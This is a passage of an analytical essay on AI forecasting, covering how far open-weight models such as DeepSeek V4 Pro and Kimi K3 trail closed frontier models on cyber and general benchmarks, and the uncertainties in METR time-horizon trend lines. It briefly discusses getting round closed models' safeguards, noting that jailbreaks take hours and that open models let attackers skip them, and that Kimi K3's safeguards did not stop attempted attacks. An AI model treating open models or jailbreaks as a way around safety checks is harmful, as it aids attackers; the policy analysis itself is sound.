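Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, trails the frontier depend heavily on the choice of test. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind on tests in five fields but found that it looked only two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. According to the think tank CFR, DeepSeek's own paper gives a lag of three to six months.

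| Basis for the estimate | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek reported, as read by CAISI | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgement | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI's separate cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated company network | Over 7 months |
| CAISI's tests in five fields | About 8 months |

DeepSeek's model did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA, scoring 90% compared with 91%. It fell well behind on private tests, scoring 46% compared with 63% on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 44% compared with 60% on converting code from one programming language to another. The most likely reason is that developers of open models work harder on well-known public benchmarks, where a high score attracts users. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, so it has some interest in finding a large gap, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. DeepSeek chose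 which results to publish, so CAISI's estimate deserves more weight.

Open models also tend to lag further behind closed ones on longer tasks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on AISI's standalone cyber tasks, but on the simulated network it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that open models lack the reliability to keep a long operation going more than they lack knowledge of cyber security. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, but those tests are probably closer to what a real attack would require.

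The gap also varies by field. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models are about seven months behind closed ones on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Some published gaps compare countries rather than open and closed models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Most of the best open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed, and American companies such as OpenAI and Amazon have released open ones.

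### Kimi K3 and the jump of April 2026

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. It performed better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |

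The American ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder. Kimi K3 completed one full attack on the network, but it never ran its own code on a target in ExploitBench, which the leading models often did. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in either test. The assessment was preliminary, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench.

Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps on the network, came out about five months before Kimi K3, within AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. However, the best closed models improved sharply between those two releases. If the same lag had applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, an open model would have matched it between August and November. AISI warned that its result couldn't be used to predict this, because the models it compared all came out before that improvement.

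The Decoder raises distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weak cyber results. The public versions of closed models refuse many requests to attack systems, so their outputs would contain few successful attacks to learn from. This would be an extra benefit of safeguards, but the explanation is speculative, and several leading Chinese companies deny depending on distillation.

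### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capabilities fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch's estimate of the lag in general capabilities rose slightly. Neither is strong evidence of a change, because AISI's two ranges overlap and Epoch's earlier figure is an average over almost three years. According to AISI's Trends Report, the gap narrowed over the year and a half before January 2025, and the trend since then depends on the test.

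Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed that a single index can mislead. On the Artificial Analysis index, open-weight models' lag behind closed models had been shrinking since 2024, and a straight line fitted to the lag reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't believe this, and found that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

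Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* argued in late November that the gap could grow to nine months. The United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation. Both changes could well slow Chinese developers, but the nine-month figure is a projection. The article also cites an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. This is compatible with Raschka's shorter lag because the two figures concern different open models.

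### How much time safeguards can buy

Even if nobody can break a closed model's safeguards, people can get the same dangerous ability once an open model matches it. Safeguards can therefore delay wide access by about as long as open models lag behind closed ones, which is roughly four to eight months based on the estimates above. The delay is shorter if the safeguards fail sooner. A company can extend it by first keeping the model internal or limiting it to trusted users, but only if competitors with open models don't catch up in the meantime.

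Seven hours of work hardly delays a skilled attacker compared with several months. Safeguards do more against people who can't develop a jailbreak themselves, and a closed model's developer can also ban attackers and fix weaknesses. Once a comparable open model is out, these people don't need jailbreaking skills or much money. At the developers' July prices, a full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

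Open-weight models can become dangerous even if they stay a fixed time behind the frontier. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, an open model six months behind can complete tasks about 40% as long as the frontier's. Six months later, the best open models will match today's frontier.

AISI calls the time it takes open-weight models to catch up an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models. A few months may be enough to update software, but probably not to replace old industrial equipment or prepare for a new disease.

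Delaying or restricting open models would also have drawbacks. Users can run them without sending private data to another company, adapt them to their own work and rely on them not to change or disappear. Some safety research by outside researchers, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights. For many purposes, being a few months behind doesn't matter. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports the research firm RedMonk's view that open models became good enough for much practical work between April and July 2026, five to eight months after closed ones.

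Open models can also help defenders. According to @IT, Hugging Face asked closed models for help during an attack, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used an open GLM model instead. After the White House hinted at restrictions on Chinese models in July, 235 companies signed a letter against limiting open models. Many of these companies sell chips, cloud services or software that benefit from open models, but the Hugging Face case supports their argument because it shows that safeguards meant to stop attackers can also block victims who need help.

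## Fitting a trend line and extending it

Estimates of how much time safeguards can gain assume that frontier models will keep improving at about their recent pace, which is measured by fitting a line to past results. Forecasting next year's results this way means inferring a trend from a few points and then assuming that it will continue. Both steps are less certain than most charts suggest.

### One set of results, many doubling times

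The doubling time between two models is the number of days between their releases divided by the number of times the horizon doubled. In METR's January 2026 results, the 50% horizon is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released on 14 March 2023) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (released on 24 November 2025). The horizon grew 91-fold in 986 days, which is 6.5 doublings of about 151 days each.

Other choices from the same results give very different answers.

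| Start | End | Days | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (3.5 minutes) | Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) | 986 | 6.5 | 151 days |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version (3.6 minutes) | Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) | 749 | 6.5 | 116 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (60 minutes) | Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) | 273 | 2.4 | 113 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Opus 4.5 at the low end of its interval (170 minutes) | 273 | 1.5 | 182 days |
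| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Opus 4.5 at the high end (729 minutes) | 273 | 3.6 | 76 days |

Starting the trend line from the later version of GPT-4 instead of the earlier one shortens the doubling time by 35 days, because it leaves out the eight months between them, when the measured horizon hardly moved. Neither start is wrong, but someone who wants to show fast progress will prefer the later one.

Measurement error matters far more over a short window. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were twice METR's estimate, there would have been 7.5 doublings since GPT-4 instead of 6.5, and 3.4 since Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 2.4. Across METR's interval for Opus 4.5, the doubling time ranges from 128 to 176 days over the long window and from 76 to 182 days over the short one. The long window gives a steadier estimate because it averages over nearly three years, but for the same reason it is slow to show a real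 change of pace.

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. For models since 2023, the line gives a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. This is shorter than the 151-day doubling time calculated from the two endpoints alone because most of the models came out in 2024 and 2025, when growth was faster, so they have more influence on the slope.

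The interval doesn't cover every source of error. METR (2026) tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same runs, and some lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Lowering Opus 4.5's horizon by 35% and leaving Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged would lengthen the short-window doubling time from 113 to about 152 days. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve dropped more steeply on hard ones.

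METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of this. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because the model did very well on a few research problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those problems. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the frontier time horizon rose from about one hour to four during 2025, a range that included only 14 tasks in the original suite. In a 2026 METR post on the method's limitations, one of the horizon paper's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

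An error in the last point affects an extended trend line twice, because that point influences both the slope and the level from which the extension starts. Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes would have to double 4.9 more times to reach a working month, or 160 hours. That would happen in December 2027 if each doubling takes 151 days, and in June 2027 if each takes 113. If Opus 4.5's horizon was really 729 minutes, the line is steeper and the extension starts higher, so the date moves to September 2026. If it was 170 minutes, the date moves to October 2028. The measurement error for one model therefore moves the forecast by more than two years.

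### Token budgets that hide progress

So far, we have assumed in this example that METR tested every model under comparable conditions. Changing the conditions can make models appear to have improved when they haven't, but real improvement can also go unnoticed if the conditions stay the same. AISI's 2026 studies of token budgets are the best evidence on this.

In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described AISI and Irregular's tests of models from November 2025 and earlier. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and a compaction tool let the models keep track of long attempts. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones, which tended to get stuck. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so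 the last few successes are expensive, though still cheap compared with an expert's time. The average run cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the 80% horizon on cyber tasks at different token budgets. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. The larger budget alone therefore produced a sixfold increase, or 2.6 doublings, with no change to the model. On a trend line, that would look like about a year of progress at the 4.7 months per doubling that AISI had estimated in February.

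At the higher budget, the best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. They gained more than their predecessors, so the frontier trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper. The Decoder gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at the lower budget. Even the lower-budget doubling time is well below the February estimate of 4.7 months (about 143 days), which used the same low budget. The February estimate started in late 2024, so much of the difference presumably comes from the time window.

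The slope is probably steeper because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the tokens needed for success rise nearly in proportion to the time a person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A cap of 2.5 million tokens therefore cuts off attempts at long tasks first. As models improve, more of the tasks they become able to do need more tokens than the cap allows, so the measured trend can flatten even if the models are improving as fast as ever.

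Adding 60% to every published trend would be a mistake, though. AISI's technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covers more fields and has more mixed results. It tested six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks outside cyber security. Each model had ten attempts per task with much larger budgets than evaluators typically use, and the paper compared the results with those at typical budgets.

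| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

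The software gains are tiny because evaluators already use large token budgets for software tasks. AISI's blog post reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks, but it starts from 1 million tokens, so the two results can both be right. METR's tasks are also mostly software, so its trend may be much less affected than AISI's cyber trend. AISI says METR's results suggest the gains may not extend to all software work.

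The gains on Humanity's Last Exam also need some discounting. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and any correct one counted. When the software reported whether each answer was right, the score rose by 25.2 points between the first submission and the last, compared with 9.3 points when it didn't. Such feedback isn't available for questions with no known answer. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the study used only 12 problems.

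McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at the same budgets over a wide range. This seems right, but it leaves open which budget to use for a single headline trend. A low budget suits questions about what a person with little money could do, and a high one what a well-funded attacker could do. Because token prices fall, a trend at a fixed cost per task would differ from the trend at either budget.

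### Record-setters and better harnesses

Most trend lines include only record-setting models, and a model can set a record partly by luck. Suppose ten models are equally good and each measured horizon could be off by a factor of two in either direction, as METR's often can. If the errors are independent, the highest measurement will average about 1.7 times the true value. With three models, it would average about 1.35 times.

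The bias affects the slope only if it changes over time. If the number of serious contenders grew from three to ten, the record would rise by about 28%, or about a third of a doubling, without any improvement in the models. That is small compared with the 6.5 doublings since GPT-4, but it is about a seventh of the 2.4 doublings since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The real effect is probably smaller, because all the models attempt the same tasks and their errors are partly correlated.

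The choice of which models to test also introduces selection. When METR moved to its new suite, it left out some models that had been far from the frontier at release because they were unlikely to change the trend. The line will be too low for a while if METR skips a record-setting model or measures it late, or if the model is unreleased.

A change of testing software can also largely determine a trend measured over a short period. When METR switched its software, o3's time horizon on the original tasks fell and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose. The doubling time implied by these two models, released in April and September 2025, was more than 14 months with the old software and about 5 months with the new. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough that part of this change is noise, but a slope between two neighbouring models is weak evidence of a trend in any case.

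Whether harness improvements belong in the trend depends on the purpose of the forecast. People use models with harnesses, so a trend that includes better harnesses is a fair guide to what AI systems can do. However, it is a poor measure of the effect of training, and it may slow once evaluators have made the easy harness improvements.

### Exponential growth, a plateau or something faster

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale, and METR's long-run data fit such a line well. The method doesn't force this fit, as Fithian notes, because METR estimates each model's time horizon without using its release date. Still, a good fit to past data is weaker evidence of continued exponential growth than it seems, since a curve that is about to level off can look the same.

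The standard curve for growth that levels off is the logistic, which starts out close to an exponential and then approaches a ceiling. The percentage by which it falls below that exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential, a gap far too small to see when the measured horizons may be wrong by a factor of two. At 50%, the curve's inflection point, it is at half the exponential's value, which is still within the error for a single model. If the exponential doubles every four months, the curve takes just over a year to go from 10% to 50%. Growth could therefore be close to its end before anyone could tell from the chart.

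Faster-than-exponential growth is just as hard to recognise early. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the one before. After 16 months, the horizon is less than twice as long as it would be with constant four-month doublings. After 30 months, it is about 50 times as long, and after 40 months the formula gives infinity, so it must fail before then.

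In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued for a plateau in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had concluded that any inflection was far off. The results differ partly because the two groups measure error differently. METR works with logarithms, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so missing GPT-4's horizon by a factor of two barely affects the fit, while a small percentage error on a 2025 model affects it a lot, and their curve mostly describes the last few models.

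The simple logistic curve has since failed. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best horizons on the original suite were about 100 minutes around June 2025, so an inflection point then suggests a ceiling of a little over three hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the low end of the interval, 5 hours, is above that ceiling.

The paper's main model treats an AI system's time horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from learning to reason in writing, each following its own logistic curve. The paper proves that a product of staggered logistic curves grows roughly exponentially at first, then more slowly, and stops growing once the last curve has flattened. On this view, the straight line on METR's chart comes from a series of separate breakthroughs, each sustaining growth as gains from the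 previous one slow, and it will continue only if new ones keep arriving. In the model, the curve for basic training passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning was due to do so in June 2026. The forecast followed METR's long-run trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

There has been little time to test this, but the early signs are against it. According to Faisal's article, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks of about a working week, while METR's long-run trend would have reached only about 14 hours by then. The general idea survives because one can always add a third S-curve, which also makes it hard to refute. Ge and colleagues say that they offer an alternative, not a forecast, and that the data can't show whether to expect another breakthrough.

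*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. It attributes the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which companies could scale up quickly because it had used so little computing power. If basic training uses 100 units of computing power and reinforcement learning uses 1, multiplying the second by ten raises the total by only 9%. Another tenfold increase raises the total by 82%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power. The post therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, perhaps returning to a doubling every seven months.

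The argument is plausible, but when a slowdown would start depends on how companies divide their computing power, which outsiders mostly don't know. Horizons were still doubling every three to four months in METR's November update, so a slowdown looks unlikely in 2026 but possible in 2027. A slowdown also wouldn't undo the earlier gains. By the post's calculation, two years of the faster growth leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend would have.

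One reader of the post thought the slowdown was already visible in 80% horizons, which seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3. The slowdown could be real, but when METR tested its method with alternative curves, recent models' 80% horizons rose by up to 100% while their 50% horizons fell. Part of the difference between the two trends may therefore come from the shape of the fitted curve.

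The case for faster-than-exponential growth rests on AI speeding up AI research. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that models with horizons of around six months would be enough to double the pace of research inside a company, and that the trend would bend upward from there. METR estimates that Anthropic had already roughly doubled its pace, mostly because of AI, when the best public models had horizons of about a week. The two doublings aren't quite measures of the same thing, and Anthropic had better models internally. But if METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly right, the feedback began at much shorter horizons than the post predicted.

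The trend line could also bend because of the tasks, even if AI progress stays steady. Apart from the flat stretch that Fithian found, difficulty for AI has risen fairly evenly with the time tasks take humans, but this may not continue for tasks longer than the current ones. If 100-hour tasks are only slightly harder for models than 30-hour ones, time horizons will rise sharply without unusually fast progress, and if they are much harder, the line will flatten.

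### How earlier forecasts turned out

The most systematic record comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made predictions between June and October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

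Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that models scored much higher than forecasters expected on MMLU, on the competition problems in MATH and on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. Superforecasters underestimated progress most. The three misses are closer to one error than to three separate ones, because the forecasts date from just before ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a single unexpected jump in general ability was enough to raise all three scores.

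Forecasts for 2025 were often too high. In a review of predictions about that year, Epoch AI argues that forecasters who overshot shouldn't change their minds much as a result. The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence registered predictions in December 2024 and found a year later that they had been somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. Forecasters are usually warned about the opposite mistake, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating practical value.

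*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of faster-than-exponential progress. It describes events up to the end of 2027 in great detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of its authors says they wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that its overall timeline was close to the lead author's median when they began writing. It is therefore fair to judge its pace as a forecast, but not to count every wrong detail as a failed prediction.

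AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) finds that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. If that pace continued, a milestone that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three years and one month. The forecasters had an interest in the result because they were grading their own work, though the grade is hardly flattering.

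The 65% average also combines slower progress with a mistaken starting point, and it includes errors in both directions. The AI Futures Project says it overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because METR hadn't yet published the trial in which developers took longer with AI. According to a reply on Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the scenario's authors, the low grade on this measure mostly reflects a correction to that starting estimate, not slower growth since. The reply also states that revenue has been higher than the scenario predicted.

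Experts have again raised their expectations for AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, both groups expected AI to have more impact than they had about nine months earlier. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* argues that the median expert forecast is still too low, judging by recent benchmark results. Panelists disagree widely, however. On a set of very hard programming problems, the median forecasts for 2030 were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected models to solve at least 60%.

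All of these test people, who use trend lines as only one of several inputs, but the lines themselves can be tested too. In its first paper, from March 2025, METR reported a headline doubling time of seven months for time horizons and said the doubling time since 2024 might be closer to three to five months. METR says horizons grew about sixfold over the next nine months. Extending the headline trend would have given a factor of 2.4, and extending the faster one would have given 3.5 to 8.

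As a second test, we can extend each of the January 2026 trends from Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon to the release of GPT-6 Astra 283 days later. This gives the following horizons.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Predicted horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 14 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 49 hours |

The reported result was about a working week, or 40 hours. Even allowing for how rough that figure is, the line with the shortest window was again the closest. This may not hold in other periods, because both tests fall in one when the pace had picked up, which made the most recent data the best guide. If growth slowed in 2027, a line fitted to data from 2024 onwards would be the least reliable, because those data include no slower period.
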